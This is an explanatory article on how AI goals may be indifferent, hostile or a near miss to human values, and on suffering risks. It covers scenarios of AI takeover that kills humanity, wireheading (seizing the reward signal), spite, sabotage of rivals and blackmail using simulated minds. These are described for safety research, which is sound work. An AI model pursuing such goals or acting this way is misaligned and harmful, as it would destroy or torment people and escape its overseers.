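# Indifferent, hostile and near-miss AI goals, and whether near misses are the worst

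## Three ways an AI's goals can differ from human values

An AI system that acts on its own needs some standard for preferring one result to another, and that standard may not match what people care about. *AI alignment* is the field of research on making the two match. Most writing about failed alignment concerns an AI that is indifferent to people and destroys them while pursuing something else. Since about 2013, a smaller group of writers, many of whom prioritize preventing extreme suffering, has discussed two other kinds of failure. An AI's goals could oppose human values, so that it seeks what people most want to avoid, or they could match human values almost completely but contain a mistake. These writers think both failures are less likely than indifference but could lead to something worse than human extinction.

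### Utility functions and goal space

A *utility function* is the usual way to describe an agent's goals. It gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible result of an action by that result's probability, adds these up, and takes the action with the highest total. Let V be the utility function that captures human values, and U an AI's utility function. V is an idealization, since people disagree with each other and often with themselves. Brian Tomasik, whose essay on the website Reducing Suffering is a main source for the ideas in this debate, assumes a single coherent V only for illustration.

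In machine learning, the corresponding object is a *reward function*, which scores the steps an agent takes. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which behavior is optimal. The same holds for utilities, so V and 3V + 7 describe the same values. Multiplying by a negative number, however, reverses every preference.

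One can picture all possible goals as points in a *goal space*. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), uses a similar picture for minds, with all of humanity in one small cluster. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to other people, but they are close together in the wider space. An AI could lie far outside the cluster. Its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with goals like these than one with human-like values.

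This rests on what Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit in principle on which final goals it can have. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

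Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, may object that a clever enough AI would discover these truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist, and even if they motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could be very good at getting what he wants. The dispute remains open. Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists moral realism as one of four directions from which to probe the theory, along with the messiness of human motivation.

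The thesis is about what is possible, so it leaves open which goals a real developer, aiming at something in particular, would end up with. It does rule out relying on intelligence alone to make an AI kind, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it to make this point in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### Indifferent, hostile and near-miss goals

A small example shows how the three kinds of goal differ. Suppose V = N + 10W, where N is the number of minds that exist and W is their total welfare. Each mind's welfare runs from −1 (a life of agony) to +1 (as good a life as possible). Suppose also that the AI has enough resources to make a billion minds or a great many paperclips.

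| The AI's goal | What the AI maximizes | What it builds | Value by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | N + 10W | a billion minds at +1 | +11 billion |
| Indifferent | number of paperclips | paperclips and no minds | 0 |
| Hostile | −W | a billion minds at −1 | −9 billion |
| Near miss | N + 10W′ | a billion minds at −0.5 | −4 billion |

An *indifferent goal* gives no weight, positive or negative, to what happens to humans or other sentient beings. An AI with such a goal may still cause suffering as a side effect of its projects, but the suffering itself does not advance the goal.

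An AI with a *hostile goal* values the suffering of others, or the frustration of their preferences, for its own sake. It keeps its victims alive, or creates new ones, because its goal requires them. Anthony DiGiovanni notes in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* that this attitude has human precedents. Some people are sadists, and many more feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires.

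In the last row of the table, W′ is a faulty stand-in for welfare. If it scores outward signs of contentment, and the minds that show the most of these signs live at −0.5, the AI fills its space with those minds and does very well by its own measure. This is a *near miss*, an attempt to give an AI human values that comes close but gets something wrong. The Reducing Suffering essay distinguishes this from the usual sense in accident prevention, where a near miss is an incident that could have hurt someone but did not. Here the attempt falls just short of success and the harm happens. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses Bostrom's term "flawed realization" for much the same thing, and adds that the flaw must drastically change the intended result.

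A near miss is not bad by definition. If the minds that scored best on W′ had lived at +0.3, the outcome would have been worth +4 billion, which is much worse than utopia but far better than paperclips. Whether near misses tend to have positive or negative value depends on the kinds of mistake that people and training methods make.

The three kinds of goal can also overlap. For example, −V is human values with the sign reversed. An AI maximizing −V loses one point for each mind it creates and gains ten by putting that mind in agony, so it does the same as the hostile AI in the table. −V is a hostile goal because of what it favors, but it is also a near miss if it came about because somebody tried to install V and made a mistake. The *Reducing Suffering* essay treats it as the standard example of a near miss.

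### What "worse than extinction" means

Adding a constant to V doesn't change which outcomes it favors, so a negative value means nothing until we choose a zero point. For this question, the natural zero is an empty universe, which has no minds and therefore no welfare. An outcome is then worse than extinction if its value is below zero. Sotala and Gloor use the same zero in a simple calculus that counts a mainly happy life as +1, a mainly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, the total is lower than that of a world with nobody in it.

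Most people already accept something like this for individuals. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients in which a majority judged being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed to be worse than death. These answers mostly reflect what people expect to feel rather than what they have felt, but some people in these conditions also choose euthanasia where it is legal. Sotala and Gloor extend the point from one patient to a civilization by analogy, which gives no evidence of how likely such a civilization is.

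Extinction involves more than an empty universe, because people have to die first. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards. The zero point applies only to the state, so eight billion violent deaths would be an additional loss. That loss would be terrible, though the number is small compared with the populations discussed in this literature. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds.

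Two terms describe the worst outcomes. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or *s-risk*, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* defines a *hyperexistential risk* as any AI outcome worse than everyone being killed quickly and the universe being filled with paperclips.

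S-risks and hyperexistential risks overlap, but they are not the same, because an s-risk depends on the amount of suffering and a hyperexistential risk on the overall balance of good and bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy beings in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. That event is an s-risk, yet the happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, and on most ways of adding up, this future is far better than one filled with paperclips. (The Center's definition differs slightly from Sotala and Gloor's, in that it compares suffering with what one should expect the future to contain rather than with Earth's past.) Conversely, a regime that kept a few billion people in torment on one planet could be worse than a quick death for all of them without causing suffering on an astronomical scale.

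How bad these outcomes are compared with extinction depends on one's moral view, though the disagreement is narrower than it may seem. Classical utilitarians add up happiness and suffering and weigh them equally, so 10^20 miserable lives are as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good. They consider a future worse than an empty universe if it contains more suffering than happiness over all time. If it contains a great deal of suffering but even more happiness, they consider it better than an empty universe, and may accept the suffering for the sake of the happiness.

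Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On some of these views, enough happiness can still make up for suffering, but the strictest negative utilitarians hold that no amount of happiness justifies an increase in intense suffering. A related position, the Asymmetry, is that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. People who hold these views rank a miserable future below extinction, as classical utilitarians do, but many of them also rank some mostly happy futures below extinction.

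Other views consider things that this scale leaves out. A rights-based theory condemns a miserable future because it violates the rights of those trapped in it. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which directs attention to the worst lives in any future. On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, including Torres's own, all the badness of extinction lies in Going Extinct, so the empty universe afterwards is no loss to anyone. *Further-loss views* count the state of Being Extinct as an additional loss, sometimes an enormous one. Some rest on grounds other than welfare, such as the possibility that humans are the only moral agents in the universe. Someone who cared only about the survival of moral agents could prefer even a wretched future to an empty one.

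In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) avoids general theories and starts from the ethics of imposing risks on others. Driving a little recklessly seems right if it gets an injured stranger to hospital in time to prevent lifelong pain, but not if it endangers pedestrians only to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson thinks that creating new happy lives may, like more intense pleasure, be a pure benefit, and concludes that efforts to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that do not raise the risk of vast suffering.

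### Two distances between goals

People debating near misses often confuse two senses in which goals can be close. Two goals can be close because they favor similar outcomes, or because a small change in an AI's design could turn one into the other.

Comparing two reward functions number by number fails to measure the first. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. For any reward function R that is not constant and a tiny number ε, the functions εR and −εR differ by almost nothing at every point but rank all policies in opposite order. Conversely, R and a million times R differ hugely but rank all policies the same way.

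Their remedy has three steps. First they strip out of each reward function everything that makes no difference to the ranking of policies. Then they rescale each function to a standard size, and only then do they measure the distance d between the two. For settings with finitely many states and actions they prove that d limits the damage. If an AI's reward function favors policy B over policy A, then the loss from moving from A to B, as the true reward function counts it, is at most

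K × (best possible score − worst possible score) × d,

where K is a constant that does not depend on the two reward functions. They also prove a bound in the other direction: when d is large, there is some pair of policies for which the loss is large.

Skalse and colleagues tried the measure on Reacher, a simulated control task in which the agent has to get close to a target. A reward function that added a second, less important target had a measured distance of 1.26 from the original, compared with 1.38 for a random function and 1.71 for the exact negative. They expected this order, but the numbers are rough, since a function equivalent to the original, whose true distance is 0, measured 0.90. In theory, the negative is as far from the original as a goal can be under this version of the measure. Once rescaled, each function is like an arrow of length one, and two such arrows are farthest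 apart when they point in opposite directions.

The theorem implies that if U is close enough to V in the first sense, following U cannot lead to disaster by V's standards. In the example above, V ranges from −9 to +11 billion. The paperclip AI gives up 55 percent of that range and the near-miss AI 75 percent. So the near-miss goal N + 10W′ cannot be very close to V in what it favors, however similar the two formulas look. A disastrous goal can be a "near miss" only in the second sense.

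The second distance, in what Yudkowsky calls "design space", is less exact. He observes that an AI that optimizes V is close in that space to one that optimizes −V, and uses this to argue for keeping V out of early AI systems altogether. Armstrong and Mindermann supply something close to a formal version. They study how to infer what a person wants from how the person behaves. Any answer combines a reward function with a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. If both are reversed, so that the person has the opposite desires and systematically acts against them, the predicted behavior is exactly the same. The shortest computer program that describes the reversed pair is also about as long as the one that describes the original. Preferring simple explanations therefore can't distinguish a reasonable account of human values from its negative.

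That result depends on using a reasonable programming language, and it concerns inference from behavior rather than accidents in building an AI. But it does show that anyone who has written down V in full needs only to add a minus sign to get −V. V and −V are therefore opposites by the first distance but close together by the second. The second distance measures only how little would have to go wrong to turn V into −V, not how often that happens, and a system that contains no explicit formula for V may have no single sign to reverse.

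### The argument in steps

DiGiovanni comes closest to setting out the whole case for worrying about near misses. With its assumptions made explicit, it runs as follows.

1. Most possible goals are indifferent to suffering. An AI that misses human values by a wide margin will probably have one of these, and the result will be extinction or something like it, with a value near zero.
2. Reversed goals and near misses take up a very small part of goal space.
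3. Developers do not choose goals at random, however. They aim at human values, and a training process that almost succeeds makes suffering an important factor in the AI's decisions.
4. An AI with such a goal has reason to create or preserve minds that can suffer, possibly in astronomical numbers.
5. If those minds are miserable, the outcome lies far below zero.
6. The harm from near misses and reversed goals, multiplied by their probability, may therefore exceed the harm from indifferent goals, even though they are rarer.

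Steps 2 and 3 are in tension, which is easy to miss when using the word "rare". A set of goals can be a tiny share of all possible goals and still be where a careful but fallible developer tends to end up.

Step 6 depends on moral weights as much as on probabilities. In the example, extinction is 11 billion worse than the best future, and universal agony is 20 billion worse. Agony is then the bigger worry only if it is more than 55 percent as likely as extinction, which hardly anyone believes. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the threshold drops to about 1 percent. For someone who sees no loss in happy lives that never begin, the only loss from extinction is the deaths of people now alive, so even a very small chance of astronomical misery is the bigger worry. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction, and accepts that this makes them a lower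 priority for people who expect the long-run future to be very good.

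## The paperclip maximizer: goals that ignore humans

The standard example of an indifferent AI is the *paperclip maximizer*, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips stand in for any goal unrelated to people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik calls the example almost certainly too simple, since a real AI might not be a unified agent with one clearly defined utility function. The example still helps us work out what a very capable system would do to humans if its goals gave them no weight.

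### What happens to humans

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives three reasons why such an AI would wipe people out. The AI could use air, water, sunlight and human bodies as matter or energy for its own goals. Humans are also potential rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. And an AI that had no use for people and didn't consider them a threat could still kill them through the heat and waste from its industry, which might make Earth uninhabitable within months. None of these reasons requires malice, and MIRI compares the AI to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because that helps it win.

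Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with a universe to exploit would still have reason to use Earth, because it doesn't have to choose between Earth and everything else. It gains by harvesting the biosphere as long as this yields more energy than the harvesting uses. It could also enclose the sun to collect the light, and people would then freeze even if it never touched them. Being useful to the AI wouldn't save them for long either. The horse population fell sharply after the invention of the automobile, and an AI that could rearrange human atoms into better workers would have no reason to keep the humans.

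The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment on Soares's essay that it left out the numbers. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would outweigh the value of their atoms. Human societies devote larger shares of their resources to preserving the environment and to many other things they care about only slightly. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than 99, and thought the most likely cause was a fight between AIs in which a delay of a few days could decide the winner. Soares replied that the essay concerned only an utterly indifferent AI, so the two disagree mostly about whether real AIs would be that indifferent.

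### Why most writers expect indifference

Yudkowsky and Soares think the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes Earth for resources in pursuit of some end and wipes out humanity in the process. Their current statement of this view is *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us at all, "we tend to die as a side effect".

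Developers do not pick goals at random, so the makeup of goal space is only part of the reasoning. MIRI also argues that when developers reward behavior, they get a system that pursues unpredictable stand-ins for whatever they rewarded. Natural selection, for example, favored good nutrition and produced a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served people well until they invented junk food. MIRI separates the problem of choosing the right goal (*outer alignment*) from the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system (*inner alignment*). It considers inner alignment so far from solved that developers are not on track for even a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe. If that is right, near misses are unlikely, because developers cannot instill a goal accurately enough to produce one.

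But AIs learn from human writing and might pick up some concern for people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They doubt that AIs adopt preferences merely because a concept appears in the training data. They also think most versions of such a preference would go badly. The AI might edit people to suit its other preferences, or grant their wishes for vengeance along with their wishes for love. An AI like this is no longer indifferent, and some of these futures look like small near misses. Yudkowsky and Soares present them as illustrations and do not expect events to take this path at all, which is a judgment about how training shapes goals.

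In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) uses "uncontrolled AI" for a system whose goals its creators never intended, or at least never intended to take control of the world. Gloor expects these goals to have nothing directly to do with sentient beings, unless the AI's design imitates the brain, but does not conclude that a future shaped by such an AI would be free of suffering.

### Suffering as a side effect

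In the example where V = N + 10W, the paperclip AI's future had a value of zero because the AI built no minds. But a project on the scale of galaxies needs more than raw material and a production line, and some of what an AI builds for it might be able to suffer. Gloor describes how this could happen through worker programs, simulations and war.

The AI would need vast numbers of subordinate robots and programs to invent technology and coordinate its expansion into space. If these components suffer, writers on s-risks call them *suffering subroutines*. Tomasik explains in *What are suffering subroutines*, on the Reducing Suffering website, that the term usually covers parts of a system too simple to speak up for themselves.

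Sotala and Gloor note that something like pain occurs in a wide variety of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to make an agent avoid harm. They also cite a hypothesis from psychology that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activities like play, which build up an individual's skills and resources. An AI that wanted obedient workers might therefore give them fear and distress but very little joy.

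This is weak evidence about machines, because evolution had to modify existing animals, while an AI could design its workers from scratch. Gloor says only that the biology "weakly suggests" a link, and leaves open whether workers that sometimes suffer would perform best. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) considers whether something else could regulate behavior as pain does, without any felt suffering, and raises doubts about it. DiGiovanni thinks much depends on how hard it is to design painless workers. Suffering on this scale is unlikely by default if designing them is very easy, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to do it if it took real effort.

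There may also be few workers capable of suffering. Tomasik points out that setting up factories on unfamiliar planets takes adaptable intelligence, but running them may not. Production could be a fixed routine with a few supervisors, or a series of very simple steps at the molecular scale. Tomasik also quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that consciousness in humans goes with new tasks that demand attention, and that a superintelligence that has already mastered everything might work with little conscious attention, like an experienced driver on a familiar road.

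How many workers suffer also depends on how simple a program can be and still suffer. Tomasik sees no sharp boundary between humans and simpler subroutines, only differences of degree. On the broadest view, even choosing an action might involve some frustration, because several units in a neural network "vote" for different actions and only one prevails. But one could equally well interpret the losing units as scoring their actions, with no stake in the result. Tomasik is undecided about how much any of this matters morally. The broad view would also count against a blissful posthuman society, which might run more of these subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories would. If suffering instead requires a particular kind of self-model, as some theorists hold, far fewer programs could suffer.

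Simulations are the second source of suffering on Gloor's list. An AI planning to expand through space might run Darwinian evolution many times over in planet-sized computers to learn how common alien civilizations are and what they value. If the simulated animals can feel, each run repeats the hunger, disease and predation of evolutionary history. DiGiovanni adds that the AI would have no reason to remove this suffering, since doing so takes effort and could make the results less accurate. The AI might also simulate human minds to study psychology. Bostrom calls it *mind crime* when such simulations are conscious and the AI mistreats or destroys them.

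Tomasik doubts that such simulations could be very exact. Simulating a planet down to its basic physics seems to require a computer larger than the planet, so even an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds at that level. To run many more, it would have to simplify, perhaps by modeling rock and weather coarsely and living things in detail. It is unclear how much detail a simulated animal can lose and still feel anything.

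This source of suffering requires a simulated mind to be a real one, but it does not require very simple programs to be sentient. The usual reason for thinking a simulated mind would be real is *computational functionalism*, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) defines as the view that computational organization determines consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says this is probably the dominant view among computer scientists, but that it rests on several claims that one can dispute separately.

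*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a conditional reply to the common objection that simulated water makes nothing wet. If consciousness depends on how a system's internal states cause one another, then a simulation whose hardware really has that causal structure is conscious, whatever anyone calls it. If consciousness depends on biochemistry or electromagnetic fields, the simulation may lack it. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, so it implies that an ordinary computer could reproduce everything a brain does without having the brain's experiences.

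Most experts who have thought about the question consider digital minds possible. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median participant gave a 90 percent probability that computers can in principle have subjective experience, and participants rated brain simulations the most likely kind of digital mind to have it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously. They also asked only about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so the 90 percent estimate is little evidence that simple worker programs suffer.

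Gloor's remaining case is war, which requires other powerful AIs. If life is common enough in the universe, expanding AIs will eventually meet, and some may be building civilizations of happy beings. They might compromise or fight over resources where their territories touch. DiGiovanni observes that AIs may cause suffering as a tactic in a conflict even if none of them wants it for its own sake (a spiteful AI would have a further motive). Sotala and Gloor give the example of an AI that creates minds and threatens to mistreat them to blackmail an opponent who cares. The blackmail works only if the opponent believes those minds can suffer, whereas an attack on a civilization of living creatures causes suffering whether or not any computer is conscious.

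### Maximizers and protectors

In all of these cases, the suffering is in things the AI builds as means to an end, not in the paperclips. Gloor infers that the amount of suffering depends on what else the AI could do with its resources, an idea he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. A paperclip maximizer can always use matter to make more paperclips instead, but a "paperclip protector", which cares only about keeping one paperclip safe, has almost no other use for matter.

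As an invented example, suppose one unit of matter can either become 10^20 paperclips or power a simulation of alien civilizations that lowers the risk of a future defeat by one in a trillion. The maximizer has 10^30 paperclips at stake, so the simulation would save an expected 10^18 of them. Using the matter directly would make a hundred times more, so the maximizer makes paperclips. The protector also improves its paperclip's chances by only one in a trillion, but it gives up nothing to do so. It therefore runs the simulation and looks for another one to run.

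The table extends this to total resources. All the shares are invented, including the assumption that suffering minds make up one part in a thousand of the computing and other supporting work.

| Use of resources | Paperclip maximizer | Paperclip protector |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 98% | almost 0% |
| Workers, research, simulations, defense | 2% | 90% |
| Held in reserve | 0% | 10% |
| Suffering minds (one-thousandth of the second row) | 0.002% | 0.09% |

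On these figures the protector causes 45 times as much suffering, although its goal sounds far more modest. The ratio depends on the two AIs doing similar kinds of supporting work. If the protector's defenses were mostly walls and simple sensors, while the maximizer needed intelligent builders on every planet, the gap would shrink or reverse. The protector might also save more of its energy for later. So the argument shows that an easily satisfied AI could cause a great deal of suffering, but concluding that it would requires further assumptions.

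The argument may apply to AIs trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to take actions that earn reward. Such a system might seize control of its reward signal and set it permanently to the maximum, which researchers call *wireheading*. It would then need resources mainly to guard the signal, much as the protector guards its paperclip. Gloor therefore suggested that people worried about suffering should give particular attention to the safety of reinforcement learners.

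Gloor counters his own argument by suggesting that easily satisfied AIs may compromise more readily. A protector gives up little by making paperclips for a maximizer in exchange for help or a promise of peace. If it turned 80 percent of its resources into paperclips and used the remaining 20 percent for supporting work, the share of suffering minds would fall from 0.09 to 0.02 percent. The same slack would let the protector switch to workers that cannot suffer with little loss to its own goal, if someone who cared about suffering had anything to offer in return. This resembles Christiano's point that a weak reason may be enough for an AI to spare humans when doing so takes almost none of its resources.

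### The baseline for near misses

Nobody knows how much suffering an indifferent AI would cause. Tomasik once gave a typical rogue AI some admittedly made-up scores, in arbitrary units: −20 for suffering subroutines, −80 for experiments and simulations, −10 for bizarre projects and −100 for the chance that it finds a way to create more physical universe. These add up to −210. A similar list for an AI with human-inspired goals adds up to about −228. Both totals are far below zero, and the difference between them is meaningless given what Tomasik calls "huge error bars".

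A paperclip future may therefore be worse than an empty universe, and a near miss would have to be worse still to be the greater disaster. Gloor thinks near misses may well be worse, because an AI that nearly shares human values might fill the universe with miserable creatures as its main project, while an uncontrolled AI would produce them only as a by-product.

The number of minds the paperclip AI creates as a by-product still affects which future is worse. In the N + 10W example, the near miss was worth −4 billion. If the paperclip AI runs 100 million worker minds, each with a welfare of −1, its future is worth −0.9 billion, and the near miss is worse by 3.1 billion rather than 4 billion. If it runs 500 million of them, its future is worth −4.5 billion, and the near miss is better.

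## The spiteful AI: goals that oppose humans

A paperclip maximizer harms people only when this helps it make paperclips. Even an AI that mistreats minds to blackmail an opponent has no reason to continue once the blackmail has worked or clearly failed. An AI with a hostile goal does have a reason to continue, because it wants the harm itself. The two might behave identically during a conflict, so how an AI treats its enemies is weak evidence of whether its goal is hostile.

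### Spite and sadism

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) call an agent spiteful if it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Spite may be aimed at everyone, at members of a particular group, or, when it is vengeful, at those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm. An AI that punishes cheaters only to deter cheating is not vengeful, since it would stop if punishment no longer deterred anyone.

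Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering in a given context. By this definition, someone who wants a criminal to suffer because "he deserves it" is sadistic even if they take no pleasure in the thought. Some other behavior only looks sadistic. In *Understanding Sadism* (2025), Buhler gives the example of bullfighting, whose spectators may simply admire the skill and feel no empathy for the bull.

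Spite can occur without sadism. Suppose a novelist wants her books to outlive her, and an AI waits until she has died and then deletes every copy. The AI has frustrated her preference but caused no suffering. Sadism can also occur without spite, as when a sadist hurts only people who consent. The two often occur together. Buhler describes someone who eats more meat in front of a vegetarian to enjoy upsetting them.

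The difference affects whether a hostile AI would be worse than extinction. The hostile AI in the N + 10W example, which maximizes −W, is a sadist and needs living, conscious victims. A spiteful AI needs only preferences to frustrate. If it wants to frustrate as many as possible, it has reason to create new agents, and the result could be as bad as with the sadistic AI. If it cares only about thwarting the people who already exist, it might be satisfied with killing them all, which would be no worse than extinction. Macé and colleagues' definition covers both.

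### How spite makes conflict more likely

A spiteful AI may also do damage by fighting when others would have settled. Macé and colleagues argue that spite makes the losses from a fight seem smaller, because the other side loses too, and makes winning seem more rewarding, because the other side ends up with less.

Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of resources. They can either agree on a split or fight, and a fight destroys 40 units and leaves the other 60 to the winner. Each AI's utility is its own resources minus *s* times its rival's, where *s* measures how spiteful it is. If each has an even chance of winning, each would get 30 units on average from a fight.

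With *s* = 0, both AIs accept any split that gives them at least 30 units, so any split from 30–70 to 70–30 avoids a fight. With *s* = 0.5, a fight is worth 30 − 15 = 15 to each AI, and a share of *x* units is worth *x* − 0.5(100 − *x*). Each AI therefore needs at least 43.3 units to accept a deal, and the range of possible deals shrinks from 40 units wide to about 13. At *s* = 1, both AIs accept only an equal split.

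When the range is narrow, a mistake can more easily prevent a deal. Suppose one AI wrongly believes it has a 75 percent chance of winning. Without spite, it demands at least 45 units and its rival at least 30, so they can still reach a deal. With *s* = 0.5, they demand at least 58.3 and 43.3 units, which add up to more than 100, so they fight.

Macé and colleagues mainly worry about conflicts in which at least one AI is reasonably well aligned. If neither AI cares about people, a war between them may destroy little that people would have valued, although it can still cause suffering. Spite could also make aligned AIs less willing to ally against misaligned ones.

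### Four ways training could produce spite

Developers could make a spiteful AI without intending to. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could select for spite.

Spite can be useful as a *commitment device*, which convinces others that the agent will carry out a costly threat. Suppose one of the two AIs makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and both get nothing if the other refuses. An AI with *s* = 0 accepts even one unit, but one with *s* = 0.5 refuses anything below 33.3 units, so a rival that knows this has to offer at least that much. The spiteful AI ends up richer, so a training process that rewards wealth will favor it. This works only if the rival can tell that the AI is spiteful. Macé and colleagues cite economic models in which selection does not favor such preferences when other players cannot observe them.

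Spite can also be a proxy for reward. Suppose two players each choose between work and sabotage. A player who works earns 10 points, while a player who sabotages gives up one of those points to take five from the rival.

| What the players do | Your score | Rival's score | Your rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 10 | 10 | tie |
| Only you sabotage | 9 | 5 | win |
| Only your rival sabotages | 5 | 9 | loss |
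| Both sabotage | 4 | 4 | tie |

If training rewards the absolute score, working is always better, because it earns 10 points instead of 9 when the other player works and 5 instead of 4 when the other player sabotages. If training rewards only outscoring the other player, sabotage is always better, because it turns a tie into a win and a loss into a tie. Two players who learn to sabotage finish with 4 points each instead of 10.

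The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld discusses this incentive in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Tournaments between AI strategies usually reward the top of the ranking, so a player can benefit from secretly making an opponent lose 100 points even if it gains no points itself. Oesterheld proposes dividing the players into two groups, matching each player only against the other group, and ranking players only within their own group, so that nobody competes for rank with an opponent they can hurt. The problem also shrinks as the number of players grows, since a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival.

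None of this proves that an agent would come to value harm for its own sake. It might learn to want a high rank and use sabotage to get it. But in a *zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, an agent earns the same reward whether it aims to win or to make the other player lose. The rewards from such games alone therefore don't favor either goal, though the two may lead to very different behavior after training.

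Developers now train language models on these games. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models play zero-sum games against themselves to improve their reasoning, and *GameSmith* (2026) scales up this kind of training with artificially generated games. The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether reinforcement learning on games with a fixed total payoff makes models spiteful, but had not published the results as of its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Competitive training can make models selfish. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning turned cooperative models into opportunists that exploited even advanced commercial systems. Such opportunism differs from spite because an opportunist harms others for its own gain.

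An AI could also infer spite from human behavior, or imitate it. *What is malevolence* cites a survey of more than 37,000 people in which over 16 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer as well. In *A behavioral measure for spite* (2026), more than half of the participants in one experiment made at least one choice that left both themselves and someone they disliked worse off, though the stakes were hypothetical. Macé and colleagues note that people take revenge in economic games even when they know they will never meet the other player again. An AI that learned from such people could conclude that revenge is worth pursuing for its own sake.

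Finally, spite could result from a *failure to generalize*, in which a motive that worked well in training goes wrong elsewhere. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to cooperate until somebody cheats and then to punish the cheater forever. If the threat works, nobody cheats during training, so the agents never carry out the punishment and training never corrects its severity. The first real cheater could then face a penalty far out of proportion to the offense. Human ideas of justice have also come to include excessive punishments, most obviously in religions that condemn sinners to eternal torment. Language models have also become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on a narrow task, though not through competition with other agents.

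### Making AIs less spiteful

Most of Macé and colleagues' proposals follow from these four routes. Developers could select models by absolute instead of relative performance, reward agents for benefiting others, and search for situations that provoke conflict in order to penalize spiteful responses. They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where a safety method depends on competition, such as Debate, where AIs argue against each other before a judge. For models that imitate people, developers could filter out vengeful examples and give human demonstrators better instructions.

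*Pedagogical Games* offers some support for rewarding consideration for others. A language model fine-tuned with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35 percent fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings, but only when the training used repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect.

One difficulty is that people sometimes want AIs to punish bad behavior. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, a research plan at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Taylor distinguishes punitiveness, a tendency to punish far more than the offense warrants, from ordinary deterrence and norm enforcement. Training an AI never to retaliate would remove all three.

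Developers who cannot give an AI the right goal may also seem unlikely to succeed in removing one bad element from the wrong goal. Macé and colleagues hope that rough influence will be enough, and that it will last because agents tend to protect their preferences. They consider two possibilities. If motives formed early in training become fixed as the AI's final goal, developers have to predict which motives will form and how they will combine. If the early stages make little difference, choosing a less adversarial training objective could still help, but only if the AI comes to value something like that objective. Macé and colleagues are not confident that either approach will work. MIRI's pessimism about inner alignment, if justified, is a reason to doubt both.

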